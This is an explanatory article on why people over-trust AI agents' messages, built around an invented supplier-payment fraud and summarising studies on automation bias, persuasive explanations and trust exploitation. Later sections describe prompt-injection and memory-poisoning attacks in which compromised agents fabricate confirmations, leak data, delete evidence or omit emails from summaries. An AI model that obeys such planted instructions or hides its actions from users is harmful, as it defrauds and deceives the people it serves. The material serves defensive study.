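# How AI Agents Exploit Human Trust, and How Showing a Message's Source Helps

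## What an agent's message is, and why its source is hard to see

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or using software, with little step-by-step direction. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent told to pay this month's suppliers opens the mailbox, reads the invoices, fills in the payment forms and writes to whoever has to sign. Much of an agent's output therefore consists of messages to people, such as reports, requests, confirmations and warnings. Readers sometimes over-trust these messages, meaning that they rely on them more than the agent's reliability in that case justifies, and attackers can exploit this. One proposed remedy is to show readers where a message comes from.

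An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Its user is the person who gives it a task. A recipient is anyone who reads one of its messages, whether or not they use that agent. When an agent reports on its work, the user is the recipient. The user knows that the agent exists, remembers roughly what the task was and can often look up the agent's records. But agents also write to strangers, such as a customer, a job applicant or a clerk at another company. A stranger did not ask for the message, has little to go on besides its text, and may not know that software wrote it.

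### One payment request, step by step

Northmill Ltd, an invented company, runs a payables agent at payables@northmill.example. The agent is allowed to prepare payments but not approve them. One morning Dana, the finance manager, finds a request from this agent on her screen to approve a payment of 18,400 euros to a supplier's new bank account. Dana is a user of the agent because she gave it the standing task of preparing supplier payments.

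The request is based on one email and involves three agents. A reading agent extracts data from incoming mail, a coordinating agent assigns the work, and the payables agent prepares the payment and writes to Dana.

| Step | How the new account appears | What has dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's email | "We have changed banks. Please pay the attached invoice to the account below." | Nothing yet |
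| Reading agent's record | Supplier name, 18,400 euros, account number | The email's address and wording, and the fact that the number is somebody's claim |
| Coordinating agent's instruction | "Record complete, supplier details updated. Prepare payment." | That the number came from an email and not from Northmill's own supplier file |
| Payables agent's request | "Payment ready for approval. Bank details are up to date." | That two other agents handled the data, and that "complete" meant only that no field was empty |
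| Dana's screen | "Northmill Payables: 18,400 euros. Approve or reject?" | The agent's full address and the limits of its authority |

No step in this chain has obviously malfunctioned. Each one shortens what came before, as summaries do. The worst loss happens early, when the reading agent takes somebody's claim about a bank account from the email and records only the number. No later step can distinguish that number from one that Northmill's staff confirmed by telephone years ago. Dana will probably also take the word "complete" to mean that the contents were checked, when it only describes the form of the record.

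The supplier may or may not have written the email. If it did, the payment is correct. If a fraudster wrote it, every row after the first in the table would still be the same.

Real agents also get people's authority wrong. Across eleven case studies, *Agents of Chaos* documents agents that obeyed people who did not own them and that misrepresented human intent, authority and ownership. Further down such a chain, Dana could get a message that a colleague wants the payment made when no colleague has seen it.

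### Three questions behind one sender name

Dana sees one name, "Northmill Payables", but needs to find out which agent produced the message, who operates that agent and what the content came from. Working this out is called source attribution. Here, the payables agent sent the message, Northmill Ltd is responsible for it as the agent's operator, and the content is based on a single email that nobody has checked.

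A sender name shows at most who sent a message, but readers easily assume it settles other questions about the message too. A genuine agent of a reputable company can pass on a false claim while working as intended, as the payables agent may be doing here.

The two kinds of reader also face different problems. Suppose the payables agent writes to the supplier's bookkeeper, asking them to confirm the new account. The bookkeeper doesn't know the agent and must first work out whether the message comes from Northmill at all. Dana has less reason to worry about that, because she sees the agent's message inside her own company's approval system. Her risk is that the content may rest on unreliable information, and knowing the sender doesn't reduce that risk.

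### Source or channel

Communication researchers use the term source orientation for whether people see an AI system as the source of a message or only as a channel between people. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, May 2026), a position paper, applies the idea to agents. The distinction changes whom the reader evaluates. If Dana sees the payables agent as a channel, she takes the request as the supplier's word and asks whether she trusts the supplier. If she sees it as the source, she takes the request as the agent's own conclusion and asks how good the agent is at spotting fraud. Both views mislead her here, because the agents did more than pass on the supplier's claim, selecting and rewording it, but none of them evaluated it.

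Jang and Sundar start from Sundar and Lee's typology, which sorts AI systems by their audience and by whether they communicate in their own right or mediate between others.

| | Broad audience | Interpersonal exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI as communicator | Creator: virtual influencers, robot reporters | Converser: chatbots, smart speakers |
| AI as mediator | Curator: recommender systems, content moderation | Co-author: auto-correction, drafting tools |

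An agent can move through all four cells within one task. In Jang and Sundar's example, a communications manager tells an agent to handle a product launch. The agent starts as converser, asking the manager about the timeline, audiences and key messages. As curator, it then monitors press coverage of competitors and ranks what it finds. As co-author, it drafts pitches for the manager to send to journalists, but stays in the background because the manager remains the apparent source. Finally, as creator, it writes and publishes press releases and social media posts. When the agent also decides for itself what to do and when, the roles become hard to separate, and Jang and Sundar think even an attentive user will struggle to say whether the agent is source or channel.

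Because of this confusion, they expect users who see an agent as simply carrying out their goals to be less likely to scrutinise its actions, question its accuracy or want an explanation. Users may also be unable to tell whether the top-level agent or one of its sub-agents decided an outcome, or whether an outside tool or data source influenced it. Someone who mistakes several agents for a single source may underestimate the uncertainty or disagreement among them. If Northmill's reading agent had marked the account number as doubtful and the coordinating agent had dropped the mark, Dana would not have seen it.

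Jang and Sundar warn that showing Dana all the agents, the obvious fix, can backfire. People who learn that several agents worked on a result may apply a consensus heuristic, a mental shortcut that treats agreement as evidence. If the interface presents the agents as specialists, an authority heuristic can have the same effect. Dana might read "three agents processed this invoice" as three checks, even though two of them only repeated what the reading agent had extracted.

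Jang and Sundar therefore want interfaces to explain more than who took part. Each step would carry a label with the sub-agent and its communicative role, such as "Curator: retrieved competitor coverage". Other explanations would cover the assumptions and weak points behind a result, whether the agents worked independently, and how the system settled disagreements. They also see a limit to this approach, because they think ChatGPT's agent mode already displays more steps than users can review.

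These arguments come from earlier research on communication and trust. Jang and Sundar report no experiment of their own and call for user studies. Their typology fits office work only loosely, because it classifies ways of communicating, while preparing a payment is an action accompanied by a message. Still, a label of this kind on the reading agent's step would help Dana by showing that the account number came from incoming mail.

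### The OWASP entry on trust exploitation

Security specialists use the term "human-agent trust exploitation" for attacks that work through a reader in Dana's position. It is item ASI09 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks from December 2025. The publisher, OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), is a non-profit best known for such lists. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, and a review board with members from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it.

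*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, gives a definition on a slide still marked "Release Candidate": attackers exploit users' over-trust in agent output through deception, emotional manipulation or "fake explainability", which leads to unsafe or fraudulent approvals. Its example is close to Northmill's case. An AI assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", but an attacker had earlier planted false information in the assistant's memory, which influenced the verification. The finance operator believes the report and approves a fraudulent payment. *Are You Sure?* (2026) points to convenience, fluent and confident language, and a human-like manner as reasons people believe such reports.

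Most other items on the list concern what attackers do to the agent or what the agent then does. In agent goal hijack (ASI01), hidden instructions in a document or email redirect the agent, which carries out the harmful act itself. Researchers demonstrated this in June 2025 with EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything in it. In ASI09 the agent produces only text, and a person takes the harmful step. Attackers often combine the two kinds of attack. In Sotiropoulos's payment example, the attacker first corrupts the agent's memory (ASI06) and then gets the money when the operator approves the payment.

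This difference affects what tests can detect. AgentDojo, a widely used test of agent security, has 629 attack cases and checks the state of a simulated environment after the agent acts. This can reveal that an agent sent a file to the wrong place, but not that a person believed a false statement.

Sources differ on which cases ASI09 covers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed events, applies the code whenever a person over-relies on deceptive or incorrect agent output and takes the consequential action. This rule doesn't require an attacker. If the supplier had mistyped its account number and Dana had approved the payment on the agent's word, the case would meet the registry's rule but not Sotiropoulos's definition. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to the open-source agent OpenClaw, also locates the problem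 in the interaction between human and agent, but it includes cases where an agent takes a risky action without asking anyone. These fit the registry's rule badly because no person is misled into acting. The survey's other form is consent fatigue, in which people who face many confirmation requests stop reading them and click "agree" out of habit. This fits the rule well. Adding confirmation requests to stop agents from acting without asking will tend to make this fatigue worse.

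Evidence on how often such exploitation happens is thin. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that confident, polished explanations have misled human operators into approving harmful actions. They attach a named incident to six of the ten items, but not to ASI09. In 36 of the registry's 487 records, a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of those records involved real harm. The agent itself acted in 380 records, of which 124 involved real harm. These figures do not show that human action is more dangerous, because many of the agent-acted records are researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which seldom harm anyone, while a person's misplaced trust probably becomes public mostly when something has gone wrong. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, warn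 against reading their counts as failure rates.

Sotiropoulos gives one list of mitigations for all ten items, including human approval for each action, validation of content before it enters an agent's memory, signed messages between agents, and provenance logs, which record where each piece of information came from. Memory validation might have stopped the fraudulent payment in his example at its origin. Approval for each action is a good defence against a hijacked agent that acts alone, but in trust exploitation the attacker is trying to get that approval. Provenance logs would contain the fact that Dana lacks, but Sotiropoulos recommends them for audits and incident response, so the people most likely to read them are investigators, after the money has gone.

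### What could stand beside the name

Dana's screen could show the sender's address, role and status, and the message's review state, before she decides. An address identifies one particular agent, here payables@northmill.example. A role, in the security sense rather than Jang and Sundar's communicative sense, is an agent's purpose and authority. This agent prepares payments but may not approve them. Status is whether the agent's identity and authority are valid now. The payables agent is active, rather than suspended, revoked or replaced. Review state is whether a person read or approved this particular message before it was sent, and in this case nobody did.

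Each of these would correct a specific mistake. If a technical check confirmed that the message came from the address shown, the address would distinguish the payables agent from an outsider using the same display name. The role would show Dana that the decision is hers and that the agent cannot already have made it. The status would show her if a request came from an agent that Northmill had shut off last month. The review state would keep her from assuming that a colleague had looked at the new account first.

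All four can be correct even if the account belongs to a fraudster, because they describe who sent the message and how it was handled, not where the account number came from. To learn that, Dana would need the reading agent to attach another line, noting that the account number came from an incoming email and had not been confirmed with the supplier, and every later agent to keep that line.

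## Why people trust agents more than the evidence warrants

Dana has watched the payables agent prepare several hundred payments, nearly all of them correct. Its request for 18,400 euros is confidently worded and comes from a sender that sounds like a department. These things make approval feel safer, but they are very weak evidence that the new account belongs to the supplier. Researchers have studied most of these influences, usually with chatbots or quiz-playing AIs rather than payment agents, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

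### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance is the share of an agent's wrong outputs that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects. If Dana reviews 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, her over-reliance is a share of the 20 and her under-reliance is a share of the 80.

| | Dana accepts | Dana rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
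| Right outputs | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

She approves 14 of the 20 items she should reject, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and rejects 4 of the 80 she should approve, an under-reliance rate of 5%. She makes the right decision 82 times, only two more than if she had approved everything unread.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer catches errors. If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, a colleague who approves 90 at random would accept about 18 of the wrong ones. Counting only caught errors is no better, since a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, therefore recommends that tests measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

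Researchers still disagree about when reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three criteria in use. Suppose Dana accepts 90% of the outputs from an agent that is right 80% of the time. She fails one criterion because she accepts outputs more often than they are right. She passes another because she accepts wrong outputs less often (70%) than right ones (95%). The third depends on what she would have decided without the agent, and an experimenter can learn that only by asking for her answer before showing her the agent's.

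A questionnaire would measure trust rather than over-reliance, though it would be cheaper. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes trust, which is a state of mind, from over-reliance, a behaviour that also depends on things like saving time and reducing workload. Dana might rate the agent 3 out of 7 for trust and still approve the payment because it is the last day of the month, or rate it 6 and still phone the supplier because company policy requires it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence that reported trust and actual reliance can differ in this way.

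### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is clearly wrong. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea to the 1980s, when people began to use computers as decision aids. Researchers identified one trigger early on. When a machine performed consistently and reliably on tasks its operator didn't fully understand, the operator accepted its actions without checking them or asking about the reasons. If that is right, better agents also make people less careful, because a reader who has seen 500 correct requests has little reason to examine the next one.

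In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call the chatbot version "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In three preregistered experiments, they gave 1,372 participants an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose short puzzles tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time (over-reliance, in the terms used above) and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's report, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Shaw and Nave found more surrender among people who trusted AI more, had lower fluid intelligence, or were less inclined toward effortful thinking.

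Making answers easy to check doesn't ensure that people check them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. The extension recorded 82 participants visiting a non-AI source on every question and 63 never visiting one. Whether people checked depended on their general trust in chatbots, but not detectably on whether the chatbot was right.

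That trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out across all the answers, so they don't show up in overall accuracy. Visiting non-AI websites didn't measurably improve accuracy either, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict.

Yazan and colleagues also excluded participants who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, for making no meaningful effort. That filter makes sense for a survey, but in an office the same people would still be approving payments, so the experiment may understate the most extreme reliance.

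### Fluent and confident explanations

A well-written explanation can lead readers to judge the text instead of checking the facts behind it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate when they saw its explanations than when they saw only its answer and its confidence.

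An attacker could exploit this. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, describe an "adversarial explanation attack", in which the attacker changes only the explanation for a model's wrong answer, not the model or the answer. They tested this on 205 adults from a US university and the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. The questions came from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models, and covered seven subjects at three levels of difficulty.

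A language model, Llama 3.3, wrote the explanations, and the researchers varied them along four dimensions:

| Dimension | Variants | Plain version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Counterfactual, key features, analogy or example, step by step, stated uncertainty, reframing | Bare rationale |
| Evidence | Citations and statistics, or equations and proofs | The model's own concepts |
| Tone | Flattering, or emotional and empathetic | Neutral |
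| Presentation | Visual emphasis, such as highlights or tables | Plain text |

After each question, participants rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. They named the explanation in 65.0% of cases when the answer was wrong and in 64.5% when it was right. Their own knowledge came next, at 19.9% for wrong answers and 24.6% for right ones. General trust in AI accounted for 14.4% for wrong answers and 10.6% for right ones.

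The average ratings show where the wrong answers got away with it:

| Ratings compared | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
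| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

Fan and colleagues stress the top row, where trust is almost the same for right and wrong answers. This holds only for ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation. Across all tasks, trust was about 0.37 points higher when the answer was right, so people did notice some of the errors. The top row probably also overstates how often people missed errors, because someone who spots one is likely to give their own knowledge as the reason for a low rating. That leaves a larger share of people who spotted nothing in the explanation group.

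The differences between subjects matter more for a case like Dana's, because in business and management participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Wrong answers to hard questions also got slightly higher trust ratings than right ones. The most effective explanations looked like ordinary expert writing. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or empathy. The most effective combination was step-by-step reasoning, citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. Wrong answers explained this way earned 0.91 points more trust than right ones. A false but sober note that the bank details "match the supplier's records" would fit this pattern better than a gushing one.

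Participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones. The gap was 1.07 points for those over 65, though this group was small. Average trust fell during the session from about 4.9 to 4.5. Fan and colleagues report that it fell much further, to nearly 2, after ten "detected" attacks in a row. But they count any rating of 3 or below as a detection, so the people with long runs are largely those who gave low ratings throughout.

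The experiment is a limited guide to behaviour. Participants rated their trust but never had to accept or reject anything, so it can't measure how often people over-rely on AI. The participants also weren't professionals working in their own field. The researchers discarded the explanations that an AI judge had scored lowest for trustworthiness, as a real attacker would, so the results apply less to average AI text.

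Experts also responded to surface features when they had to act on their judgement. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams, each with two AI teammates. On the bonus questions, a team gave its own answer, saw the AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then settled on a final answer. Quotations and similarity in wording were among the best predictors of which explanation a team would follow. Whether an answer was correct depended more on how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was.

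The confidence scores had little influence. Teams cited them in 2.2% of the revisions that a researcher coded from video, and those revisions were right only 52.3% of the time. The experiment didn't compare the scores with confident prose, which may well persuade people more.

### Names, job titles and human-like manners

A human-like name or manner encourages readers to treat software as a colleague. They may then give it the goodwill they would give a colleague, or feel that the work is someone else's responsibility, and either way check it less. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites two older experiments on trust. In one, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. In the other, human-likeness was among the strongest predictors of whether people trusted and complied with a robot.

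Results for AI systems that communicate in text are mixed. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a neutral chatbot and half a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (p = .030), but the difference in agreement across all answers was not statistically significant (p = .077). Warmth also had no significant effect on accuracy or on whether people checked other sources. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested advice from panels of AIs and found that a human-like appearance made no difference on average to accuracy or reliance. People still rated some qualities of the human-like panels more highly, including their usefulness, so a questionnaire alone would again have been misleading.

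*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a working paper by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), reports the experiment closest to Northmill's situation. One of its examples is an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which extracts invoice data and drafts approval memos but cannot release a payment without a manager's sign-off. In its survey of 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart.

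In the experiment, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Managers in the same profession saw the same documents, and only the stated author differed. Some read that they had used an AI tool to write them. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex.

Across the whole sample, the stated author made no significant difference to any main outcome, but an effect appeared among managers whose organisation charts already list AI agents. In this subgroup, those reviewing ALEX-3's work scored 7 percentage points lower on review accuracy (about 16% in relative terms) than those reviewing the AI tool's work. The score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of their flags that were real errors. The managers reviewing ALEX-3's work also took less of the responsibility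 themselves (down 9 points) and assigned more to the AI (up 8 points).

Over-trust doesn't fully explain this, because the same managers asked for an extra review 44% more often, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. People who believed ALEX-3 would have had no reason to ask. Wiles's explanation, in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, is that managers feel the work is "already not my job". Dana could likewise approve a payment, assuming that somebody else will catch a mistake.

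The subgroup result is tentative because, if 23% of the final sample belonged to the subgroup, only about 60 of these managers saw each of the three versions. The experiment also cannot show which details mattered, because the versions differed in more than the name. ALEX-3 had a place on the organisational chart and six months on the team, whereas the manager had "recently started using" the AI tool.

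Some accounts omit the main qualification. O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors, as if this applied to managers in general. So does the consulting firm BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by members of the research team and a colleague.

Naming an agent after a real person may give people a different reason to trust it. In interviews for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), workers and managers expected people who trusted a particular manager to transfer some of that trust to an agent modelled on them, which the paper calls "borrowed credibility". They also thought this trust was fragile, because it depended on the agent faithfully reflecting what the manager would want.

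### Agreement among several agents

Experiments directly support Jang and Sundar's warning about the consensus heuristic. Readers who see several agents agree tend not to consider whether the agents worked independently.

Agreement among agents is stronger evidence when they work independently. Suppose three agents each misread the account number on 20% of invoices. If they read each invoice separately and their errors are unrelated, all three will misread the same invoice 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one agent reads the invoice and the others copy its result, all three will be wrong 20% of the time. Separate readings would still not protect Dana from a fraudster who supplied the account number, because all three agents could read that number correctly.

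*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) showed people the separate results an AI had derived from different kinds of input, along with its combined advice. The study fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether these results agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Participants still followed the advice more when the results agreed. Both results came from the same model, which makes shared mistakes likely. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people also conformed to unanimous AI panels and relied on them too much, and including a dissenting AI reduced both effects.

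Agreement between the AIs was the quiz players' most common reason for changing an answer, accounting for 54.8% of the coded revisions. It was usually a good reason, and every one of those revisions was correct. But when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

Agreement can also make people reject good advice. When one of two AIs repeated a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. In an office, an agent that repeats what Dana already believes could likewise lead her to reject good advice.

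### "Specialist" labels

The other shortcut that Jang and Sundar describe is the authority heuristic, in which the reader sees a specialist's title and doesn't ask what the sub-agent did. If Northmill renamed its reading agent "Bank Details Specialist", readers might trust it more, even though it would still only copy numbers out of emails.

The evidence for this cause is the weakest, and none of the experiments above tests it directly. Fan and colleagues found that authoritative-looking evidence raised trust in wrong answers, which hints at such an effect, but they varied the content of explanations and never the title of the agent giving them. Wiles and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a specialist label either, because it gave ALEX-3 a name and a place on the chart along with its position.

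In the quiz tournaments, the AIs had no such labels, only uninformative nicknames such as "Magicarp", and players didn't know at first how good each AI was. After watching them play, teams picked AI teammates roughly in order of their actual performance, especially at the in-person tournament, where players talked more about the AIs. The players had the advantage of quickly seeing whether an answer was right, but Dana may not learn that a payment went to a fraudster until the real supplier asks for its money weeks later.

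### When people trust too little

Gor and colleagues' main result was that quiz teams trusted AI too little more often than too much, contrary to the usual worry. The teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time.

These rates are not comparable with Dana's 70%, because they leave out some wrong answers that teams accepted. The 1.7% excludes teams that had no answer of their own and adopted a wrong one, because they had no correct answer to give up. In about half of all cases, a team had no answer or wasn't confident in the one it had, and it then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. The players were right to hold to their answers when they knew something, but they mostly deferred to the AI when they didn't.

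In the fast buzzer rounds, teams could let an AI answer on its own and mute it if it kept giving wrong answers. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting an AI, but they often misjudged when to do it. They muted it too late in 73% of cases. In another 18% they muted it too early, by almost ten questions on average, and lost points it would have earned them.

Yazan and colleagues found under-reliance too. The strongest predictor that someone would reject a correct answer was their belief that the question was too hard for the chatbot. The same belief helped people when the chatbot was wrong, so general scepticism reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, and general trust does the reverse. To accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones, people need information that helps them tell the two apart.

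The two errors seldom do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) notes that a community health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, but one who accepts a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. The harms are also unequal at Northmill. If Dana doubts a genuine request, she has to call the supplier on a number already on file, and the payment may go out a day late. If each call costs 20 euros of staff time, avoiding a single loss of 18,400 euros would pay for 920 calls.

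## How a compromised agent deceives its own user

In agent-mediated deception, an attacker corrupts an agent so that it misleads its user. The attacker tampers with something the agent reads, remembers or uses. The agent then completes its task well, but the result includes the attacker's change. The user accepts the result because it is the work they asked for.

So far, the fraudster at Northmill has needed only a plausible email, because the agents lost track of where the account number came from. A fraudster could also hide an instruction in the attached invoice, in text that a person would not see but the reading agent would process. If this worked, the reading agent would record that the supplier had confirmed the new account by telephone. The other two agents would pass this on, and Dana's screen would show the false confirmation. Anyone who traced the account number back through the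 records would then find a phone check that never happened, rather than a claim that nobody had checked.

### Corrupting what the agent reads, remembers or does

In *Are You Sure?*, a February 2026 study, Li, Dai and colleagues sort these attacks by the part of the agent they corrupt. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) with nine tasks, each containing one attack.

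| What the attack corrupts | The user's task | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert puts an odd spelling into a letter |
| Reading | Choose a job candidate | Hidden text in a CV inflates the candidate's qualifications |
| Reading | Write a medical report | A tampered questionnaire produces a far too high depression score |
| Reading | Assess a candidate's code | A comment in the code skews the assessment |
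| Reading | Answer a question from the web | A web page makes the agent stop searching and invent citations |
| Memory | Get advice on a software package | A planted guide leads the agent to recommend a malicious package |
| Memory | Book a medical appointment and a flight | Health details from the appointment end up in the flight booking |
| Memory | Review and answer email | The agent sends private data to the attacker and deletes the evidence |
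| Action | Compare ways to travel | A tool's description makes the agent overstate a competitor's fare |

The flight booking case can happen without an attacker if the agent fails to keep two tasks separate. A user who reads the cover letter closely can notice the odd spelling, but nothing in the result shows that emails were deleted.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attackers can make an agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in outside material for the agent to find. The researchers ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 AI models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. In one scenario,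 a user asks for urgent emails, and the compromised agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary.

About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

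Some newer agents are much harder to corrupt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using agent versions from July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Anthropic models running with an automatic safety check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a similar check and 19.03% without it. The test left out the protections in each company's browser extension, so the results reflect the models more than the finished products.

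### Why the user is not on guard

Phishing messages come uninvited from strangers, and many people have learned to ask whether such messages are safe. According to *Are You Sure?*, when an agent returns a result the user requested, the user instead asks whether the work is done.

A phisher has to convince a person, but in agent-mediated deception the attacker has to get past the agent, which then presents the false result in its usual style and in the context of the user's own task. Standard phishing advice does little to help Dana, because the request comes from the right address, she was expecting it, and it contains no strange link. The stranger's email did arrive at Northmill, but the reading agent opened it and she never saw it.

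Households are beginning to use similar arrangements. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* quotes the security expert Hed Kovetz, who won't give personal agents such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots access to his email and bank details. He worries that attackers could exploit agents that read mail and pay bills, or that the agents could exceed their instructions.

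The contrast with phishing is plausible, but HAT-Lab doesn't test it. Its participants dealt only with agents, so the results can't show whether the same people would have caught more attacks in ordinary email.

### What people noticed in HAT-Lab

The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. About 89% had a university degree, 39% worked in IT, and most used AI every day or frequently. Each person completed three of the nine tasks. The instructions presented the tasks as ordinary work, but every task contained an attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of the trial runs on that model.

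Each participant saw one of three warnings. The mildest was a one-time notice at the start, like a cookie banner. The second was a small icon and warning beside every reply from the agent. The strongest was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious and stayed until the participant acknowledged it.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

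| Share of attacks noticed | One-time notice | Constant reminder | Interrupting alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | 8.6% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| IT professionals | 6.8% | 18.4% | 22.2% |
| Everyone else | 9.6% | 21.5% | 26.5% |

Participants noticed something odd more often than they could tell what had happened. They correctly described the attack in 2.7% of cases under the one-time notice and 17.2% under the alert, and even with the alert they missed three-quarters of the attacks.

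The paper presents the 8.6% as a share of participants, but its percentages match shares of tasks. They correspond to participants noticing something in 47 of 549 tasks under the notice, 36 of 180 under the reminder and 45 of 180 under the alert. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once. That is more than the 8.6% suggests, but most participants noticed nothing in three attacked tasks.

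A bigger problem is that the group sizes are inconsistent. The paper describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the percentages fit only the second set. If the assignment was not random, differences between the people in each group could explain some of the difference between the warnings.

Every task also included an attack, so nobody knows how often participants would have called a clean result questionable. An alert may simply prompt people to answer "yes" or "unsure". The rise in correct descriptions is better evidence that alerts help, because vague suspicion wouldn't produce a correct description, although the alert may have given away part of the answer. Outside the laboratory, software would have to recognise suspicious output before it could alert anyone. It would miss some attacks and also interrupt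 people over harmless results, and people would then be more likely to ignore the alerts.

HAT-Lab also measured what people said they had noticed rather than whether they accepted the agent's work, so its figures aren't rates of over-reliance. Someone can notice nothing and still reject a badly argued candidate ranking, or feel uneasy and use it anyway.

### Experts and confident users

*Are You Sure?* calls the lower rates among IT professionals the "Expert's Paradox". The researchers think specialists use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's work but assume the process behind it is sound. A programmer might check whether a recommended package does the job without asking why the agent recommended it.

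The evidence for this is weak. Across all three warnings, IT professionals noticed 44 of 357 attacks (12.3%) and everyone else noticed 84 of 552 (15.2%). If we treat each task as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. Only 21 of the IT professionals saw the interrupting alert.

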